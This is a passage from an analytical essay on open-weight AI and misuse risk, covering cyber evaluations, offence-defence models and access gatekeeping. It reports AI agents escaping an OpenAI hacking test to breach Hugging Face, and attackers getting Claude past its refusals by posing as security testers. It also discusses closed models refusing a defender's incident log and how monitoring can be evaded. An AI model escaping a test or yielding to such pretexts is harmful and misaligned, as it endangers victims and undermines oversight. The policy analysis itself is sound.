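Less than a year later, open models could do a good deal more. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open models on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from easy to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

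AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that came out seven months before it and was not among the best even then. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones overall, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, which agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks.

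The simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be more capable than their results showed. It also warned that the lag might change, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps it had recorded, and open models had yet to match them.

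A lower price is another kind of uplift, and tests of ability don't measure it. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. These figures are based on advertised prices, and actual costs may differ. Someone attacking thousands of small businesses may gain more from a price difference of that size than from a more capable model.

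AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. It did better than GLM-5.2 and completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But on a harder test, built from 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models ran their own code by exploiting about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The two institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall ability is less certain.

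The gap is a few months for some kinds of hacking and much wider for the most difficult kind. An open model in 2026 could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a poorly defended network, but it would be much less useful for breaking into software that a large company has spent years securing.

But these tests don't show how much help a criminal would get, because the American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, and the public gets them with the safeguards on. CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For someone the closed models would refuse, Kimi K3's 32% should be compared with whatever help those models still give after the refusals, which no published test measures. Kimi K3 could trail by a wide margin on these tests and still be the most useful model that person can get.

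### Who can use a frontier open model

Tse and colleagues doubt that the largest open models help amateurs directly, since altering a model of that size takes specialists and a lot of hardware. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with nearly the resources of an AI company. They think the risk from frontier models comes mainly from the better-resourced groups.

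The difficulty of removing a model's safeguards protects us less than it seems to, because only one group has to do it. A professional team can remove them and publish the result for ordinary users to download. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes analyses that found numerous open models with their safeguards disabled, or with extra training for harmful tasks. These analyses show that such models are available, not how much they are used, and some people presumably have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. Still, a would-be attacker may be able to download an altered model without having the skill to make one.

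### Misuse on record

The best-documented harm from open models is sexual imagery, including images of child abuse. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This comes close to direct evidence of marginal risk, because most offenders chose these models over other available tools. The filters and account bans of closed services probably influenced that choice.

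Kapoor and colleagues described how this works for images of adults. Earlier tools required some skill, but once someone has adapted an open model to produce images of a particular person, anyone can use it. They also cited a concern that AI-made images of child abuse would overwhelm the police, who have to work out which pictures show a real child in danger.

This case is much clearer than biology because the AI model does nearly all the work of making an abusive image, and the image is itself the harm. The software is small enough to run on a laptop, whereas a person making a germ needs materials, equipment and practice, and must succeed at every stage. In the earlier model of strong and weak attackers, the number of steps has fallen to about one, so the weak attackers, who are numerous, do most of the damage.

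There is less evidence on other crimes. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found well-documented cases of criminals using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious such cases are. It also cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI to help with cyberattacks.

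AI companies' reports of misuse are biased because the companies can see misuse of their own services, but not a gang running an open model on its own machines. A tally of reported cases would therefore make closed models look worse than they are relative to open ones. But this bias doesn't show that there is a large amount of hidden misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Open models have improved enormously since then, but higher test scores are not evidence that people have used them to commit crimes.

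### What the lack of a catastrophe shows

There is no recorded catastrophe caused with an open model, which is real evidence against the more extreme predictions. If open models had created a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of three years without one would have been only 12.5%. Anyone who thought the models of 2023 or 2024 would make mass killing easy for amateurs should admit they were wrong.

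Three years without an attack are almost no evidence about smaller risks. Righetti estimated the yearly chance that a small group starts an epidemic with a virus it has made at 0.15% without further help from AI and 1% with it. The chance of three years passing without such an epidemic is 99.6% on the lower estimate and 97% on the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should, after those three years, put the chance that the lower one is right at just under 51%. Yet a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that might kill millions would be a very good reason to act.

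Three years also overstates how long attackers have had, because the most capable open models are only months old. Someone who began preparing an attack with one of them might not have finished. Hong's trial also gives a reason to expect few attacks with earlier models, since novices did not clearly benefit from models better than those the public could then download. Both sides should therefore have predicted few if any attacks up to 2025.

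The same reasoning works much better for common crimes. Fraudsters and hackers make so many attempts that a large effect from open models should show up in the totals within a year or two, if someone were counting carefully.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or act after the harm is done if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting is an especially bad way to learn about rare disasters, because the data come only from disasters that have already happened. Experiments are quicker, but they need enough participants. A new trial would need about 700, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12% in the share of novices who finish the central tasks.

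## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Defenders can download an open model too. If they gain more from it than attackers do, publishing it can make everyone safer even though some criminals will use it.

### Arming everyone

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) granted that "Bad Guys" would try to hurt people with powerful open models, but he thought they would be outnumbered: "Most people will use these models to create, and to protect." He asked whether readers would feel safer if the world's leading experts on hacking and biological weapons could all work with the best models and share the results, or if only a handful of people at one company could.

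Howard also argued that a model must be able to find a weak point to exploit it, so defenders with the same model can find it too. His example was a desktop DNA printer that could make a dangerous germ. He admitted that securing every such printer would be a big job, but thought it smaller than restricting all the world's computers. This argument is strongest where finding a weakness is most of the work of fixing it.

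Three years later, much of the industry signed an open letter making a similar claim. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) argues that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can easily trace or reverse the changes people make to them. The signatories include OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, but not Anthropic.

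Defenders could also get comparable capabilities from a closed service, so the letter's point supports open weights only if closed services turn defenders away, cost too much, or can't meet some other need. Hugging Face ran into this problem the same month.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offered two thought experiments in *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. One person with a "cybersecurity superintelligence" could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, "all of our technical systems would become more secure than today". He added that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and so will get more out of the same model.

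Lawsuits are a poor analogy for hacking. Equally good lawyers roughly cancel out because both sides know about the lawsuit, each gets a turn to speak, and a judge decides. A hacker picks the target and the moment, and usually needs only one way in. The lawyer and hacker examples also both compare a single holder with everybody, which leaves out intermediate arrangements, such as giving software companies a model some months before the public gets it.

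Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed with much of it, but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worried him most. He thought a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a worry and wanted rigorous pre-release tests to settle it. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population.

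In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compared Zuckerberg's plan to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping the good ones would outshoot the bad. He pointed out that Cold War strategists built careers on keeping two nuclear powers stable, and this plan would have billions of players. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a model that finds a flaw can also help close it, while a gun can't stop a bullet. Wroe accepts that AI is not just a weapon. His better point is that there might be a period of carnage before defenders come out ahead, even if they eventually do.

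### What decides which side gains

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term for several things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions. If AI made break-ins more common but less damaging, for instance, people who think it favours attackers and people who think it favours defenders could both claim to be right.

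*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to assist it. The paper responds to a debate about GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI initially withheld in 2019. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before telling the public. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

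Shevlane and Dafoe thought that software security was unusually favourable to defenders. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely and reaches millions of machines over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects people less than one might hope.

Defence is harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a whole building from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, so owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. For some weapons there is hardly any defence. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

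Who gains from publication also depends on what each side could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who have the skills to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. For model weights, these are people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. Some of the strongest defenders are large technology companies that can train their own models, so a release may add little to what they already have. Small companies, universities and volunteer programmers gain more, but so do criminals with similar skills.

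AI misuse can also exploit habits that nobody can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice and would lose a lot by giving that up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, partly because many harms from AI are harder to fix than a software flaw. The paper came out before language models could find software flaws in large numbers. When attackers use AI against software, defenders can respond with an ordinary patch, so the objection no longer applies to those attacks. It still applies to fraud and biology.

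### When both sides improve at once

A wide release makes attackers and defenders better at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled the effects of this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). Their main example is the *zero-day*, a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users don't.

Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each searching at random. The chance that defenders have missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so the expected number of zero-days in attackers' hands is

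A × (N − D)/N

The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column assumes each side finds exactly that number.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so better tools give attackers more zero-days. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, attackers have few left to discover, and better tools help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where a defending army is weak until it has enough troops to cover the whole border.

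This gives some support to both Zuckerberg and Wroe. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which corresponds to the bottom row. Wroe's carnage would come in the middle. Judging by the last column, that middle period could last a long time, because an attacker who needs only one flaw is almost as well off when each side has found eight as when each has found five.

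More computing power for defenders does help. If attackers and defenders each find four flaws, attackers can expect 2.4 zero-days. If defenders find eight, that falls to 0.8, although attackers still have at least one about two thirds of the time. A shared model could also help, because two groups that use the same tool may find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours defenders. Attackers with a private model might find flaws that other tools miss.

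The model leaves out some of the defenders' difficulties. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders must find them faster than they appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also stresses that the result is good news only for companies that invest in security. If a company finds only one of the ten flaws in its software and attackers find all ten, the attackers can still use the other nine.

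For some kinds of attack, greater investment by both sides may never come to favor the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that defends itself by shooting down missiles. If its interceptors stop 80% of incoming missiles, two out of ten get through, or 20 out of 100. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the damage, because the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks to future work, so their model doesn't show whether biology is more like software or more like missiles.

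### A software flaw and a new virus

Suppose an open model helps one person find a flaw in a popular web server and another make a new airborne virus.

The makers of the web server write a patch once, and copying it costs almost nothing. Every machine that installs it is safe from that flaw for good. Some owners will be slow to install it, and the attacker may break in before they do, but the number of possible victims falls every day. AI can also help with nearly every step of the defence, because finding the flaw and writing and testing the patch are all done on a computer.

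The attacker's virus copies itself, while factories have to make the vaccine and nurses have to inject it one person at a time. If ten infections double every five days and nobody changes their behaviour, there will be about ten million after 100 days. Suppose that designing the vaccine takes one month, and testing, making and distributing it takes another 17. A model that designed it instantly would shorten the 18 months by less than 6%.

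The attacker has physical work to do too, and Hong's trial suggests that much of it is difficult for a novice. But the attacker needs only one successful batch, while defenders may need billions of doses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even with a very capable protein predictor, defenders may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model.

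As defences besides vaccines, Zuckerberg wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it.

These proposals are sensible, but limiting materials keeps weapons away from attackers, whereas Zuckerberg's general argument was for giving everyone the same tools. Because he had exempted biology, Wroe doubted that his strategy could be reliable for hacking. The strategy could still work for hacking, because software is easier to repair than people. But given the exemption, the examples of the lawyer and the hacker can't settle whether wide access to AI in general helps defenders more than attackers.

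On biology, Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree mostly about how easily an attacker could get the necessary supplies. If widely available materials are enough, as Amodei fears, controls on materials won't help much. If some necessary ingredient or machine is rare, Zuckerberg's plan could work even with capable models available to everyone. Little research exists on the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

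### Finding flaws and fixing them in 2026

Since the spring of 2026, defenders have been able to find software flaws far faster than they can fix them. In April, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It added that the time people needed to check, report and patch them now limited progress.

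Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for open-source software from the same day. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, about 6%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share was bound to be low. But Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira that found a growing backlog. Anthropic was reporting about 25 flaws a day, and projects were visibly fixing about one and a half. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within five hours, so they weren't ignoring the problem. Tuskira estimated that a fix takes three to five months to reach the companies that use the software.

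Schneier (2026) doubted some of this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found something "fishy" in the data, objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Outside firms confirmed about 91% of the flaws they checked, so most of the reports seem to be real. That few of the flaws had patches matters more here than whether the model is unusual.

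In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw is closed once defenders find it. Suppose defenders fix only 6% of the flaws they find. If there are ten flaws and both sides find them all, attackers can use an average of 9.4 instead of none. Better search tools would help defenders very little until repairs caught up.

The backlog extends well beyond one company's project. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly update. In November, outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, America's aviation regulator and other organisations suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems.

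Estimates of how long repairs take vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use, based on data from February 2026. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) gives an average from the security company Synack, which fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Organisations that pay for regular security testing are probably quicker than most.

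Attackers can be much quicker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives one of Google's examples, a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study announcements and patches and work out how to exploit the flaws. If so, a published fix also helps criminals find the flaw, and anyone slow to install the fix may be worse off than before.

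Even so, the number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number disclosed. Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. It counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total, while the number of disclosed flaws has more than doubled.

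In another count, the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rate for other flaws is roughly the same. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that for now the best models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. He may be right, but the count doesn't measure damage, and one flaw in widely used software can cause more harm than hundreds of others.

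The 2026 record also doesn't show how open release would turn out, because Anthropic kept Mythos's weights and gave selected defenders access, which gave them a head start. The AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, and Tuskira estimated that getting a fix into use took three to five months. Defenders who start as soon as a closed model is ready might therefore have just enough time to protect themselves before attackers can download a comparable model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched the same projects while about 94% of the reported flaws had no known patch.

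That is a reason to give defenders a model first, but not to keep it from everyone else permanently. Fifty partners can't look after the software of every school, clinic and small business, and Zuckerberg is right that securing all those systems will require giving many people capable tools.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an open model helped defenders of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, with work that closed models had refused. The intruder was a system of AI agents that took many thousands of separate actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend.

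Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring alerted staff to the attack. They needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So the staff ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

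Nobody outside knew who was responsible when Fortune (2026) covered the story on 20 July. OpenAI then disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) later added that one of them was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. According to Fortune, Hugging Face named Anthropic's Opus and Fable in its next report as the models that had refused "a large part of that work".

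The case shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency and that an open model can be good enough to use instead, as the signatories of the July letter said could happen. Zuckerberg slightly overstated this when he wrote that companies like Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the log, but lists the repairs separately and doesn't say that any model made them.

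The case tells us much less about bad actors, because there weren't any. The agents belonged to a company that had lost control of its own test, and the attacking models that Hugging Face and OpenAI identified were closed. Keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, so closed models aren't necessarily safe, but it doesn't follow that publishing the weights would have made anyone safer. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, and it will work with attack commands for them as readily as it does for defenders.

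Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It had AI specialists on staff and the hardware to run a large model, and a small hospital would have neither. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly old-fashioned lessons from the incident, such as isolating any machine that runs outsiders' code and monitoring credentials. Those precautions would also help against human intruders, whichever models are available.

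Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Only a local model could have kept the stolen credentials in-house. But a closed service could have helped with the log if its provider had been able to confirm, during the emergency, that the person sending attack commands was investigating a break-in.

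## Whether a gatekeeper can pick out good actors

The companies whose models refused to read Hugging Face's log could not tell that the people asking were the victims. Premise 3 of the case against restriction is the more general claim that no one can reliably pick out the good actors. People who hold it usually add that someone who is honest when they get access may not be honest a year later.

### Identity, purpose and conduct

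A gatekeeper can check who people are, ask what they want a model for, and watch what they do with it.

Checking identity can establish that an applicant is a certain nurse at a certain hospital, but not what she plans to do, and someone planning a first crime has no record to find. A gatekeeper that knows who its users are can still turn away people it has banned, and can give the police a name if something goes wrong. The prospect of arrest will put off many fraudsters, but not the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would act to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

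A gatekeeper learns little by asking applicants their purpose if nobody checks the answer, since a criminal will claim to test security for a living just as an honest tester will. The gatekeeper can learn more by contacting the applicant's employer or the owner of the network they say they are testing. Even then, an applicant who told the truth about their job might also use the model for something else.

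Conduct is better evidence, but a gatekeeper sees it late and it is often ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. It adds that sophisticated bad actors use this ambiguity to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

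The sceptic is right that nothing a gatekeeper can check proves good intent. But a gatekeeper can let in fewer bad actors without being sure about anyone, and a calculation shows how much this helps.

### A million applicants

Suppose a million people apply to use a powerful model and 100 of them are malicious. The gatekeeper refuses 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
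|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 |
| Refused | 95 | 49,995 |
| Admitted | 5 | 949,905 |

Of the 50,090 refusals, 99.8% are mistakes. The screen correctly classifies 95% of the people in each group, but legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken refusals.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is malicious. About one in 527 refused applicants is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of all applicants. Admission doesn't show that a user is harmless either. Only about one in 190,000 admitted users is malicious, but nearly all admitted users would have been harmless without screening, and the gatekeeper doesn't know which five are malicious.

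Still, there are now five malicious users instead of 100. As with the bank and its fraudsters, this is an excellent result if each can do only limited damage. If one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, how much the reduction helps depends on how likely each attacker is to succeed. The table uses the formula from the section on how many bad actors it takes, and assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently.

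| Each attacker's chance of success | At least one success, 100 attackers | At least one success, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 99.997% | 41% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 97% |

A gatekeeper does the most good when a model gives each attacker only a small chance of success. It would then take many attempts for one to succeed, so the screen removes most of the danger. The screen hardly matters if each attacker has an even chance, so a gatekeeper does much less good with a model that makes mass killing easy.

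Often nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Under the uncertainty that Bostrom assumed, halving the number of attackers cuts the risk by only 5% or 10%. A twentyfold cut is about 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 0.3 for halving, so it would reduce the risk by 22% to 43%. More than half of the risk would still remain.

The example overstates how well a gatekeeper would do. It gives each malicious person only one try, but if they can reapply under new names, with an independent 5% chance each time, about half of them will get in within 14 tries. It also assumes that nobody changes after being admitted. If one in 10,000 of the legitimate users turned malicious each year, there would be 95 more malicious users after a year, bringing the total back to 100. That rate may be far too high, but the admitted group is so large that even a tiny rate matters, so checking people only at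 admission is not enough.

### Spies who claimed to be security testers

A gatekeeper that accepts a stated purpose without checking it can end up helping bad actors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

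Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but Claude complied when the operators said they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, with people stepping in mainly to approve important decisions.

Anthropic detected the group from its conduct in mid-September, once the attack had gone on for long enough. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

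This supports the sceptic's view of stated purpose, but it doesn't test proper vetting. The operators had to convince a model, and Anthropic does not describe anyone contacting the security companies they claimed to work for. Monitoring wasn't a clear success either, since some organisations had already lost data. But if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer could not have detected the misuse or warned the victims.

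The case is also known only because Anthropic caught the attackers. Anthropic can't count the campaigns it misses, so one success is little evidence of its overall detection rate.

### Fake accounts and a ban on foreigners

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, got access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says they used more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*, and developers routinely do it with their own models.

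Fortune (2026) reported these claims as Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, but it competes with all three companies and has long argued for tighter controls on exports to China. Copying a rival's product also isn't what this report means by being a "bad actor". The case is still useful as a test of access controls, which performed badly.

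When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, which is the problem of repeat applications on a much larger scale. Individual requests looked harmless, but the same kind of request arriving tens of thousands of times stood out. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but banning an account doesn't recover the answers it has already received.

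Leaks of this kind affect the larger dispute because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights. Amodei has said that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a closed model whose vetting can be evaded helps to produce open models that anyone can use without vetting. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for some kinds of account and looking for coordinated activity across many accounts, so it now relies on both identity and conduct.

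In June 2026, the US government tried to use identity in a much blunter way. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

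The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. While the controls were in force, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients that AI developers might need internal controls to check their users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

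Even a perfect nationality check would have screened poorly for malicious people. About 96% of people are not American, and nearly all of them are harmless, while some Americans are malicious. The order makes more sense if its purpose was to keep the models from foreign governments, but a foreign government can recruit an American or use a false identity. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard to judge whether the order suited its purpose.

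Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards and that their report had reached the government. Anthropic tested weaker models that were already available, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says they could find the same software flaws. By that account, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, although it also says that government researchers at CAISI considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

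### Short lists and vetted professionals

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to a short list of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for a limited preview and that OpenAI had told it which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) made the stronger claim that the government had to clear customers first. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. According to Quartz (2026), the list had about 20 partners, and CAISI evaluated the model in the meantime.

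A list of 20 is very safe mainly because it is short, and the gatekeeper's skill at judging character adds little. If the gatekeeper drew 20 names at random from the million applicants in the example, the chance of including even one malicious person would be 0.2%. But the gatekeeper would also turn away more than 999,000 legitimate people. OpenAI said that such a restrictive process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

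Vetted-access programmes try to avoid this problem by giving different people different versions of a model. OpenAI began one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It verifies individuals' identities automatically, and its highest tiers give access to models that have extra training for security work and refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. Help Net Security reported that by April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

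Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works in a similar way and now has three tiers of access. People don't need to join for everyday tasks such as reviewing their own code. They may need to join to analyse malicious software or test whether a flaw is exploitable, because the ordinary safeguards can interrupt that work. An earlier version of the rules blocked some prohibited uses even for security professionals who had applied online and been approved.

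Tiers of access greatly reduce wrongful refusals in the example. Suppose everyone gets the ordinary version without applying, and only 10,000 security professionals and the 100 malicious people apply for the less restricted one. The same screen now wrongly refuses 500 people instead of 49,995, and those 500 can still use the ordinary version. It still stops 95 of the malicious applicants. About 16% of refusals are now correct, up from 0.2%.

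But the five malicious people who get through are now among about 9,500 users, or one in 1,900, compared with one in 190,000 in the first example. Malicious people apply wherever the dangerous abilities are, so a verified group can contain a much higher proportion of them than the public does, even when the screen works as well as before. Limiting those abilities to verified users also makes a stolen account more valuable.

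These programmes are hard to evaluate because a malicious person who passes the checks and waits to act looks just like an honest user. A company can count the people it later bans, but that gives only a minimum for the number it should have refused.

### Logging, limiting and revoking

A defender of restriction can accept all of this and still argue that the gatekeeper doesn't need to judge character. It can let in strangers if it records what they do, limits what they can do, and cuts them off when something looks wrong. Releasing the weights permanently gives up these powers, so the comparison is between having a gatekeeper that makes mistakes and having none.

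Monitoring is most effective against long projects. If an attack takes 20 sessions with a model, and each session has a 10% chance of alerting the gatekeeper, an attacker will finish unnoticed only about 12% of the time. Of the five malicious users who got past the screen in the first example, fewer than one would finish on average. GTG-1002 is roughly this kind of long project. An attacker who needs only one session, however, has a 90% chance of finishing unnoticed. The 12% figure assumes that each session has an independent chance of detection, but a disguise that works once may well work 20 times.

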